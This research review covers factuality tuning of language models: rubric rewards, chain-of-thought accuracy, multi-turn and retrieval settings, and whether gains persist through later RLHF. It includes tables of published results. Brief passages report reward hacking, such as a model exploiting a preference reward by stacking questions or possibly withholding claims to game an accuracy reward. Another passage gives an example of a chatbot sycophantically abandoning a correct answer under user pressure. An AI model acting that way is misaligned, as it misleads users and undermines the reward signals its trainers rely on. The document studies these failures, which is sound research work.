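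In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score answers against checklists written by models other than the one being trained. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist of required and optional points for a question, and another model merges the two. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points add at most 0.2, but only if the answer covers every required point. An answer with four of five required points therefore scores 0.64, however many optional points it includes.

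They trained two reasoning models on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to draw on. In the table, "supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. The "detail and judge" reward adapts the one from the Meta study but replaces smoothed precision with an all-or-nothing check, so it is not a fair test of the original. The balanced reward weights support at 0.5, the rubric at 0.4 and a relevance judge at 0.1.

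| Model and reward | Supported | Rubric coverage | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 21.4% | 45.9% | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and judge | 30.8% | 41.8% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Balanced | 27.3% | 49.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untuned | 20.6% | 36.4% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
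| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Support, detail and judge | 49.6% | 22.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Balanced | 38.2% | 46.1% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 9.2% | 5.6% |

CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, and the creative writing evaluation compares quality. Both lie well outside the training tasks. Rewarding only support lowered performance on both, while the balanced reward improved both models' performance on them and raised the share of supported answers. Neither evaluation measures factual accuracy, so the results show how a factuality reward affects other abilities, but not whether its factual gains transfer.

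LongFact is more informative about accuracy without documents. There, the balanced reward raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were fully supported from 14.9 to 19.1 percent under one judge and from 19.6 to 24.6 percent under the other. On biographies, the share fell from about 10 percent before tuning to zero, although Wang and colleagues describe the biography scores as near zero throughout. Coverage also fell sharply, by a similar amount under all five rewards, so a likely explanation for the drop is a difference in how they ran the test.

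### Does the chain of thought become accurate too?

Most of these rewards check only the final answer, so a model could make a false claim in its reasoning, leave it out of the answer and still receive the full reward. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases in which a model has learned a fact but misstates it partway through a chain of thought because of the surrounding text.

Checking the reasoning directly has had mixed results. In their joint training on short and long questions, Wang and colleagues compared rewards that checked every claim in the chain of thought, ignored the chain of thought, or checked a short summary of it. Checking every claim helped when the model had a reference document but lowered its accuracy on LongFact. They suspect the checker treated tentative ideas, including ones the model later corrected, as final claims. Checking the summary gave more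 balanced results, and they used this version in their main experiments.

Calibration-aware generation keeps doubtful ideas in the model's reasoning and teaches the model to label them. *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore to check each reasoning step and marked the step as reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that were supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, removing or softening content from unreliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. The model learned to imitate the reasoning, the labels and the shorter answer, so this is supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

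The training questions were requests for explanations from ELI5, yet some of the largest gains were on biographies, where Qwen3-8B's F1 score rose from 39.9 to 49.7. The labels also seem to influence what the model writes, since changing unreliable labels to reliable ones made the answers longer and the reverse change made them shorter. The full method shortened answers by 56 to 63 percent but reasoning by only 3 to 13 percent. The improvement therefore comes mainly from choosing what to include in the answer, and false claims can remain in the reasoning.

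An example from the Meta study shows why a careful-sounding chain of thought is weak evidence of accuracy. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model left out several details that the starting model had invented, such as the name of a founder. But its chain of thought also included the claim that the hospital's address should be correct because it had "verified it before," although the model had no documents or search engine to check it against.

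Yu and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought that is factually correct from one that shows how the model reached its answer. Checking claims can test only the first property. Testing the second requires changing parts of the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes. The experiment with reliability labels does this, but only for the answer's length.

### Mathematics and coding

A factuality reward would be of limited use in a reasoning model if it weakened skills such as mathematics and coding. Chen and colleagues tested their binary reward on ten measures of general ability, including two mathematics tests and two coding tests, and report no loss in either area. They also stopped training if any of the ten scores fell by more than 10 percent. This was a sensible precaution, but it means they used the same tests to help select the model and to evaluate it. Tests that played no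 part in the stopping rule would have given stronger evidence.

Joint training on short and long questions affected two models differently. The scores below are for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Before | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-7B | Final answer checked | 66.6% | 49.2% |
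| MiMo-7B | Reasoning summary checked | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer checked | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning summary checked | 62.5% | 47.5% |

Each year's set has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's largest loss is about two problems. MiMo's gains of three to five problems are larger, but the training data included mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, which probably explains much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B declined because their data was worse than the data its developers used. Isolating the factuality reward's effect on mathematics performance would require another run without the mathematics problems.

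## Multi-turn conversation and retrieved documents

Prompts that include earlier conversation turns or retrieved documents are much longer than the bare questions used in most factuality tuning. No published experiment appears to compare a model before and after closed-book factuality tuning in either setting. The closest evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy and abstention combines well with retrieval, but that some ways of improving recall make a model more likely to ignore information in its prompt.

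Closed-book training adjusts $\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$. With a document $d$ in the prompt, the answer comes from $\pi_\theta(y\mid d,q)$. In the $n$th turn of a conversation, it comes from $\pi_\theta(y\mid q_1,a_1,\ldots,q_{n-1},a_{n-1},q_n)$, where $a_i$ is the model's own answer to $q_i$. The same weights $\theta$ produce all three distributions, so tuning the first also changes the other two, but the training data includes no check on whether those changes are improvements.

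### Three failures in one conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the chemist Irène Joliot-Curie. The chatbot correctly replies that she was born in Paris in 1897, but says she won the Nobel Prize in December 1934, a year too early. When the user asks how old she was at the time, the chatbot answers 37. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong because it relies on the earlier error.

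The user then objects that Irène was surely born in Warsaw. The chatbot apologizes and agrees, abandoning its correct answer. It adds that her mother, Marie Curie, also came from Warsaw, but only Marie did. Finally, the user asks when "she" died, still meaning Irène, and the chatbot answers 1934. Marie Curie died that year, but Irène lived until 1956, so the chatbot has lost track of which person the question is about.

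A program that checks claims one by one could miss this last error. If it takes "she" to mean Marie Curie, it will find plenty of support for 1934. A checker for conversations has to use the whole exchange to determine what each claim refers to. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes DiaHalu, a benchmark that tests for such inconsistencies in dialogue.

### How accuracy changes over several turns

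*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how earlier turns affect a model's answers by asking each model 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The lead-in questions were fixed, but the model wrote its own answers to them, so its mistakes stayed in the history. The benchmark scored only the last answer. Since the final question was the same both times, any consistent difference comes from the conversation.

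Each question has a reference answer. Factual F1 combines the share of a model's statements that the reference answer supports with the share of reference facts that the model covers. Hallucination F1 does the same for contradictions. In conversation, Qwen2.5-7B's factual F1 fell from 19.9 to 17.7 percent, while its hallucination F1 rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 percent. Qwen2.5-32B's factual F1 fell by less than one percentage point.

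Some of the decline reflects longer answers. Qwen2.5-7B used nearly 50% more words per correct fact, and a true statement that isn't in the reference answer lowers precision as much as a false one.

Two further experiments suggest that errors in the conversation history are the main cause of lost accuracy. When annotators replaced the model's earlier answers with accurate ones in 100 finance conversations, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the final question than when it answered that question alone.

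For the other experiment, Chen and colleagues chose 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked alone, and altered the turn before each. An irrelevant but correct turn lowered accuracy, an irrelevant error lowered it more, and an error related to the question lowered it by far the most. Some decline was likely even without the alterations, because choosing questions that GPT-4o had answered well favours lucky answers. But luck can't explain the differences between the three kinds of history, because all three used the same questions.

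*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which the follow-up questions vary. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. Outside programming, the checker looks up the source cited for each claim and can read its full text. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the content. In one published example, a model cited the right paper on SimpleQA but described the benchmark's questions as time-sensitive, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

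Without web search, the hallucination rate averaged 60.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The rates aren't comparable with VeriScore results, because a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

On the three subjects that require citations, the rate rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they found that 3 to 20 percent of the false references in the first turn came back later. Since most did not come back, direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have asked for finer details, which would raise the error rate even in a fresh conversation. In programming, the rate fell as requests narrowed from a whole program to a single function. *KnowMT-Bench* repeats the same final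 question, which is the better design for testing factuality tuning.

### What single-turn tuning could change

Tuning could improve a conversation without teaching the model anything about conversations, because the early answers would contain fewer errors to build on. For example, a model might get the final question wrong 20 percent of the time after a correct earlier answer and 60 percent after a wrong one. If tuning cuts the share of wrong earlier answers from 40 to 20 percent, errors on the final question fall from 36 to 28 percent, even though the model is just as prone to build on its mistakes as before.

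Factuality tuning could also hurt multi-turn conversation, because a model that has learned to leave out doubtful facts may leave out some that a later question depends on.

A test could separate these effects by running the conversations twice. In the first run, the untuned and tuned models would each write their own earlier answers, which would show the total effect. In the second, both would receive identical histories, some accurate and some with a planted error, which would show whether tuning helps a model recover from a mistake. Both models should also answer the final question without the earlier turns, to show how much of any gain appears in a single turn.

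The closest results so far come from models trained for a specialist field. HuatuoGPT, a medical model based on Qwen2.5-7B, had a factual F1 of 34.5 percent on single medical questions, compared with 29.6 for the original model. In conversation, the scores were 33.9 and 27.4, so its lead grew from about 5 points to 6.4. Fin-R1, a finance model also based on Qwen2.5-7B, scored one to two points below the original on finance questions, both singly and in conversation. The medical result shows that a gain from training can persist in conversation. But it is based on 201 questions, and the training was meant to build general medical expertise, so it is weak evidence about factuality tuning in particular.

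There is even less evidence about how tuning affects a model's response to user objections. Stronger recall might help a model keep a correct answer, but general caution might make it abandon one sooner. A test has to include both justified and mistaken objections, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on mistaken objections alone.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the user disputes every answer. The user is mistaken about the 60 correct answers and offers the right answer to the other 40 questions. Before tuning, the model gives up 15 of its correct answers and accepts 30 of the corrections, so it ends with 75 right answers. After tuning, it gives up five correct answers and accepts 12 corrections, so it ends with 67. A test with only mistaken objections would show a clear improvement, although the user gets fewer right answers overall.

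### Rewards that span a conversation

A reward for a single answer can leave out that answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained only on the next reply improve that reply but make the conversation as a whole worse.

Training on whole conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the same paper's experiment with an ordinary preference reward, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate test, MindEval, rose and then fell. The model exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward as in single-turn training, such as higher scores for replies that stack several questions. This reward doesn't measure accuracy, but a model could exploit an accuracy reward in a similar way, for instance by making as few claims as possible until the last turn.

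*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewards accuracy across turns. The method splits a question into pieces and reveals one per turn. The model should answer if it eventually receives every piece, and abstain if the conversation stops early. For example, a user might ask what a trip will cost and give the number of travellers, but never mention the fare. The proportion of unsolvable training conversations is adjustable. The model writes its own replies throughout, so it also practises on conversations in which it has guessed too soon.

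This trains a model to notice when a question lacks necessary information, whereas closed-book factuality tuning mostly addresses gaps in the model's memory. The same approach could be used to train factuality, with conversations that contain planted errors and mistaken objections and a reward based on the accuracy of the final answer.

### Agreement with the document and with the world

Researchers call an answer's agreement with a supplied document contextual faithfulness. A faithful answer is usually also true, but not always. Suppose a retrieved page gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951, while the model would correctly answer 1955 without the page. Answering 1951 would be faithful but false. The most useful reply would give 1955, although that is unfaithful to the page, and point out the discrepancy. If the page instead reports an election held after the model's training, and the model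 would otherwise name the previous officeholder, following the page is both faithful and true.

Whether a model should rely more on its memory therefore depends on how accurate the documents are. For example, on questions where memory and document disagree, the document might be right in 80 percent of cases, memory in 15 percent, and neither in the rest. A model that follows the document 90 percent of the time and its memory otherwise gets $0.9\times 0.80+0.1\times 0.15$, or 73.5 percent, right. If tuning makes it follow the document only 70 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 60.5 percent. With poor documents, right in only 20 percent of cases while memory is right in 75 percent, the same change raises accuracy from 25.5 to 36.5 percent.

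The best evidence that improving recall can weaken faithfulness comes from methods that don't change the model's weights. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on Llama-2-Chat. DoLa and ICD change how the model picks its words, while ITI and TruthX edit its hidden states. The paper measured faithfulness with MQuAKE, which supplies false facts and asks questions that depend on them.

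In one prompt, Stan Lee is the creator of the wrestling programme WWE Velocity, and German is the official language of the United States. The question is which language is official in the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. To reach the expected answer, German, the model has to recall that Stan Lee's wife, Joan, was a US citizen.

The table gives results for the 7B model. The last column shows how often the model gave the expected answer on MQuAKE, with ten worked examples in the prompt.

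| Method | TruthfulQA (MC2) | FActScore | Follows the supplied facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.8% | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 61.3% | 66.5% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| ITI | 54.7% | 62.4% | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 65.3% | 32.7% |

Every method made the model less faithful to the supplied facts. Bi and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the answers and found that the methods made words from those facts less likely and words from the model's memory more likely. TruthX, which improved TruthfulQA scores the most, also reduced faithfulness the most.

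However, ITI lowered faithfulness by almost 14 points without improving either measure of factuality, so better recall can't be the whole explanation. The interventions may also have damaged the model's general ability to follow a prompt, since some failures were answers that ignored the format of the worked examples.

The test also counts a correct objection as a failure. One reply followed the supplied facts as far as Joan Lee, then pointed out that the language of the United States is primarily English. Many users would welcome that correction. The results show that these methods make a model less likely to accept false statements, but they don't show whether it would also reject true statements that are new to it.

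Preference tuning might behave differently from all four methods. It rewards accurate recall, which could have the same side effect. But its prompts are closed-book, so training never directly rewards the model for overruling a document.

### Does tuning add to what retrieval gives?

Retrieval alone improves accuracy but leaves many errors. In *Stable-RAG* (2026), responses from untuned Llama-3-8B contained the reference answer for 34.2 percent of questions without documents and 45.7 percent with them, averaged over three sets of short questions and two retrieval systems. The gain depends heavily on the retrieval system. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, one system added 9 points and the other added 4.

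*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the most informative comparison of tuning with and without documents. It uses GRPO to train models on short questions from CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50 percent confident. The table averages results over CRAG and three question sets not used in training. The last column is the remainder after subtracting both correct and wrong answers from the total.

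| Model | Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | After | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Before | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | After | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | Before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | After | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
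| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Before | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | After | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Here, retrieval mostly added correct answers and tuning mostly removed wrong ones. Among the tuned Qwen models, adding documents to the prompt doubled the share of correct answers and hardly changed the share of wrong ones. With documents in the prompt, tuning still cut the share of wrong answers by 35 percentage points for Llama and 32 for Qwen.

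Retrieval doesn't make such tuning redundant. With documents, untuned Llama declined fewer questions and gave more correct answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. Tuning corrected this overconfidence and kept the benefit of the documents, and the share of correct answers rose by almost 7 points.

The results show some transfer between sets of questions. Although training used only CRAG, Llama's wrong answers on HotpotQA with documents fell from 49.0 to 14.9 percent, and its correct answers rose from 44.6 to 52.3 percent. The results don't establish that closed-book tuning transfers to retrieval, because they don't show whether the same model was tested in both settings or a second model was trained with documents in its prompts.

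The result also depends on the reward and the algorithm. When Wei and colleagues penalized abstention as heavily as a wrong answer, Llama with documents got 52.2 percent right and 47.7 percent wrong, and almost never declined. When they replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama declined nearly every question on CRAG, and its correct answers fell to zero. Training with DPO on stored preference pairs gave 41.0 percent right and 51.1 percent wrong, only a slight improvement on the untuned model. Since much factuality tuning uses DPO, such tuning may well add less to retrieval than *TruthRL* does.

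There is less evidence about how tuned models handle irrelevant or false documents. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, tuned Llama declined to answer 84.5 percent and got the other 15.5 percent wrong, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong. The retrieved documents may have lacked the answers to many of these questions. But the subset reflects how hard the questions were for the models, and it doesn't separate irrelevant documents from false ones.

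The closed-book methods remain untested in this setting. Zhang and colleagues tested PKUE only on closed-book tasks and name reading comprehension and summarization as tasks still to be tried. Other studies used documents during training. The FLAME pilot wrote training answers from them, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used them to compute the reward.

When *From Refuse to Richness* rewarded only supported claims, scores fell on CL-bench, which tests learning from the prompt, even though half of the training prompts included a document. This gives some reason for concern, and training without any documents could do more damage, though much of the drop may reflect shorter answers.

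A direct test would ask one model the same questions before and after closed-book tuning, under four conditions: with no document, with a document that contains the answer, with an irrelevant document, and with a document that contains a false answer. If tuning improves accuracy without a document but doesn't change it when the document contains the answer, tuning duplicates what retrieval already provides. If it improves accuracy in both cases, it adds something beyond retrieval. If it lowers accuracy when the document contains the answer, tuning has made the model use the document less.

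Some of the questions should be about events that happened after the model was trained, so that the answer can only come from the document. A model that had learned to avoid unfamiliar facts would do worst on these.

### Retrieval during a conversation

Retrieved documents can also restore much of the factual accuracy that models lose in multi-turn conversation. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B had a factual F1 of 17.7 percent in *KnowMT-Bench* conversations. Searching once, with only the final question as the query, raised it to 40.2 percent. Searching at every turn with the current question raised it to 41.0 percent. Searching at every turn with the full conversation gave 37.8 percent, probably because the queries included earlier mistakes.

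Searching at every turn removed nearly all of the loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that it reverses the loss, because the score was 0.2 points above the 40.8 percent that the model reached on single questions with retrieval. That lead is too small to support their conclusion, and the hallucination score was slightly worse than on single questions (2.0 compared with 1.9).

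Having Qwen2.5-32B first select the relevant parts of the conversation helped much less, raising its factual F1 from 22.1 to 24.1 percent. Asking it to refine its own answer lowered hallucinations a little but cut factual F1 to 19.8 percent. A factuality reward that mainly teaches caution could have the same effects.

Search prevents invented sources better than it prevents invented content. The table shows how often each occurred on *HalluHard*'s research questions, where one claim can fail in both ways.

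| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source, but half of its claims went beyond what the source supported. This is partly because it cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias, and many papers are available mainly as PDF files that the models couldn't open from the search results. Search didn't reduce hallucinations in every area. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it.

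These remaining errors are a natural target for factuality tuning, but closed-book training may not fix them. A model that describes a paper from its title alone needs to learn to make only claims that the retrieved text supports. The reward would have to check each claim against that text. FActScore and VeriScore check claims against their own evidence instead, so they can credit a claim that the model's source doesn't support.

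### Training aimed at documents

Some researchers train faithfulness directly. *Context-DPO* (2024) introduces ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages with deliberate errors. Its pipeline takes a true fact from Wikidata, generates a passage around it, and then swaps one entity for a false one. A passage might move a company's headquarters from Paris to Madrid. The benchmark includes simple questions, questions that require several steps of reasoning, and questions with several conflicts at once.

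DPO can use such passages in training pairs where the preferred answer follows the passage and the rejected one follows the model's memory. This trains the model to defer to the document even when its memory is right, which conflicts with closed-book tuning. This deference is useful when a company's chatbot answers from a current price list, but dangerous when the documents come from the open web, where anyone can publish a false page.

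Ordinary chat models already follow documents fairly well. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports scores for untuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, several of which focus on conflicts between a passage and the model's memory. Accuracy ranged from 4 to 41 percent without the passages and from 53 to 79 percent with them. The remaining failures leave room for training, but some models may need little, so a developer should measure the starting model first.

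*Stable-RAG* uses DPO for a narrower problem. Reordering the same documents in the prompt can change a model's answer, and the method trains the model to avoid the hallucinations that result.

Benchmarks like ConFiQA can't measure whether training with documents harms closed-book accuracy, because every question comes with a passage. Wang and colleagues trained on tasks with and without reference documents together, which seems a sensible precaution, but checking every claim in the chain of thought still helped on tasks with documents and hurt on tasks without them.

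The missing comparison would be easy to run. After training a model to follow altered passages, an experimenter could ask it the same questions without the passages. If a model that learned to accept Madrid in place of Paris now answers Madrid from memory, the training has damaged its knowledge. If it still answers Paris, it has learned to follow the document only when there is one.

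## Keeping the gain through later instruction tuning or RLHF

Developers often keep training a model after factuality tuning, to make it more helpful, safer or better at reasoning, and this could undo the gain. No published study appears to have tuned a model with a factuality reward, trained it for general helpfulness, and then measured its accuracy again. The closest experiment, part of the FLAME study, suggests that most of a gain on biographies can survive. The tendency to abstain seems easier to lose, especially when the later training rewards only correct answers.

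### Measuring what the model keeps

A fall in accuracy during later training doesn't prove that the factuality gain has faded, because general preference training can also lower the accuracy of a model that never had factuality tuning. The test therefore needs a second model that receives only the general training. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the starting model, $A_F$ its accuracy after factuality tuning, $A_G$ its accuracy after general training alone, and $A_{FG}$ its accuracy after factuality tuning followed by general training. The share of the gain that the model keeps is

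$$R=\frac{A_{FG}-A_G}{A_F-A_0}.$$

The denominator is the original gain. The numerator is what factuality tuning still adds once both models have had the general training.

### The FLAME recipe

FLAME builds accuracy into both stages of ordinary chatbot training. Lin and colleagues start with Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. A model sorts the instructions into those that call for facts, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee," and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In the supervised stage, the model learns from the human answers to the non-factual instructions. For the factual ones, it learns from answers that the pre-trained model wrote after being shown five similar instructions with their human answers. This is meant to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts.

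The DPO stage adds 20,000 machine-written instructions. The model writes several answers to each instruction and rates them for helpfulness, which gives ordinary preference pairs. For factual instructions, a separate checker also measures each answer's factual precision against retrieved documents. The answers with the highest and lowest precision form a factuality pair, unless their helpfulness ratings differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. DPO then trains on both kinds of pair together.

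In the table, the win rate is the share of 805 AlpacaEval instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of a model trained the ordinary way (on human answers, then on helpfulness pairs). The other columns give factual precision in percent on 183 biographies, the 241 factual instructions in AlpacaEval, and 141 prompts from FAVA. For the biographies, the numbers of correct and wrong claims are in brackets.

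| Supervised answers to factual instructions | DPO pairs | Win rate | Biographies | Factual AlpacaEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 38.6 | 54.4 |
| Human | Helpfulness | 50.0% | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8% | 47.1 (19.8 / 23.9) | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9 (23.7 / 30.3) | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| Model's own | None | 29.1% | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) | 41.4 | 54.2 |
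| Model's own | Helpfulness | 50.4% | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| Model's own | Both | 51.2% | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Biography precision rose by 4.8 points in the supervised stage when the model's own answers replaced human answers. After DPO on helpfulness pairs alone, the advantage was still 4.0 points, or 83 percent of the gain. On factual AlpacaEval instructions, 2.3 of the 2.8 points remained, or 82 percent. On FAVA, there was no gain after the supervised stage, but there was a 2.1-point advantage after DPO.

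This is encouraging, but the gain came from choosing the supervised answers carefully rather than from a factuality reward. The later training was also fairly gentle, because its preference pairs came from the model's own answers. With 183 biographies and one training run per row, the difference between 4.8 and 4.0 points could easily be chance. Although the model kept most of the gain, its wrong claims per biography rose from 19.5 to 28.7 during the helpfulness training, above the 26.8 of the model trained on human answers without DPO.

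Training for both goals together worked better. Compared with the ordinary recipe, full FLAME gained 5.6 points on biographies, 7.1 on factual AlpacaEval instructions and 6.0 on FAVA, with a win rate of 51.2 percent. The supervised stage accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points on biographies, while the factuality pairs account for 4.8 of the 7.1 on AlpacaEval. Factuality pairs alone gave a win rate of only 40.8 percent. It also helped to limit factuality pairs to instructions that call for facts. When Lin and colleagues made them for every instruction, including requests for stories, the win rate of the model trained on human answers fell from 51.7 to 46.8 percent, though its biographies became slightly more accurate.

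Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at full size and confirmed the accuracy gain but not the claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness. Full FLAME beat the ordinary recipe by 2.6 points on biographies, about half the published gain, and its win rate was only 37.7 percent. They had to replace the unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference. They didn't train a model on its own answers and then on helpfulness pairs alone, so the 83 percent figure has no independent check. That figure would have been hard to check anyway, because the supervised stage gained only 0.7 points on biographies in their version.

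General preference data may even be necessary for the factuality gain. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, and mixes general preference data into its factuality training. It reported a gain of 24.8 points in F1 at 100 with the general data and a loss of 0.4 without it. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma-2B, without the general data, and its score fell by 2.6 points. That agrees with the published loss, but they didn't run the version with general data, so the large gain remains unconfirmed.

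### Effects of general training on truthfulness

In the FLAME study, the pre-trained model scored 53.1 percent on biographies with five examples in its prompt. Supervised training on human answers lowered this by 8.4 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO on helpfulness pairs, even though DPO made AlpacaEval answers 64 percent longer.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found a similar pattern in four older models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first used supervised training to make each model imitate the preferred answers in Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, then applied either DPO or PPO, an online reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25 percent, and the supervised stage caused most of the fall. These small models may have started not far above chance, since each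 question had only four or five options. Multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence about written answers.

Both studies suggest that a later supervised stage is more likely to reduce a factuality gain than a later preference stage is. Amatya and colleagues' retraining gives another reason to expect this. In the methods they tested, the supervised stage largely set the length and format of the answers, and the reward-based stage that followed hardly changed the scores. A new supervised stage on answers from another source could therefore replace the shorter, more careful style that factuality tuning had produced.

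### Distance from the tuned model

Preference training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which can protect the gain. In its standard form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The best possible model under this objective is

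$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model can give either a short, accurate biography or a longer one with errors. Before factuality tuning, it gives each half the time. After tuning, it gives the accurate one 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Later training then uses a reward that is $\beta$ higher for the longer biography, which divides the odds by $e$, about 2.7. The tuned model then gives the accurate biography 60 percent of the time, while an untuned model with the same later training would do so 27 percent of the time. Factuality tuning still raises accuracy by 33 points, slightly more than the original 30, even though the tuned model's accuracy has fallen by 20 points.

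This protection depends on using the tuned model as the reference. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the formula gives 27 percent in both cases, and the gain disappears. Real training stops well before reaching this ideal solution, so some of the gain would probably remain. The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in the later training, so if these include no biographies, nothing directly limits changes in how the model writes them.

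Other evidence suggests that the explicit penalty matters less than whether the model learns from its own answers or from another source's. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with either supervised training or GRPO, without a distance penalty, then tested earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. As performance on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

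The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 71 percent of the variation among the language models and 96 percent in a small image-recognition experiment. In that experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own outputs and so tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

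In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in both Llama and Qwen models. They attribute this to training on the model's own outputs rather than to a distance penalty. However, both studies measured the loss of general abilities. A factuality gain may depend on a recent change in style or caution, which later training could reverse without harming those abilities.

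### Training for two preferences in turn

A factuality gain could also be lost because the goal of later training conflicts with factuality. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then another, in both orders. Each stage used the model from the end of the previous stage as its reference. The scores below are the percentage of test pairs on which training had strengthened the model's preference for the better answer, so the starting model scores 50.

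Training in the opposite order supplies the missing control, because its first stage shows the effect of the later goal alone. The last two columns give the share of the gain kept. The first of these compares the final score with 50, and the second uses the formula for $R$.

| First goal, then second | After first | After both | Second goal only | Kept, no control | Kept, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
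| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0 | 61.4 | 41.1 | 67% | 119% |
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 34% | 107% |
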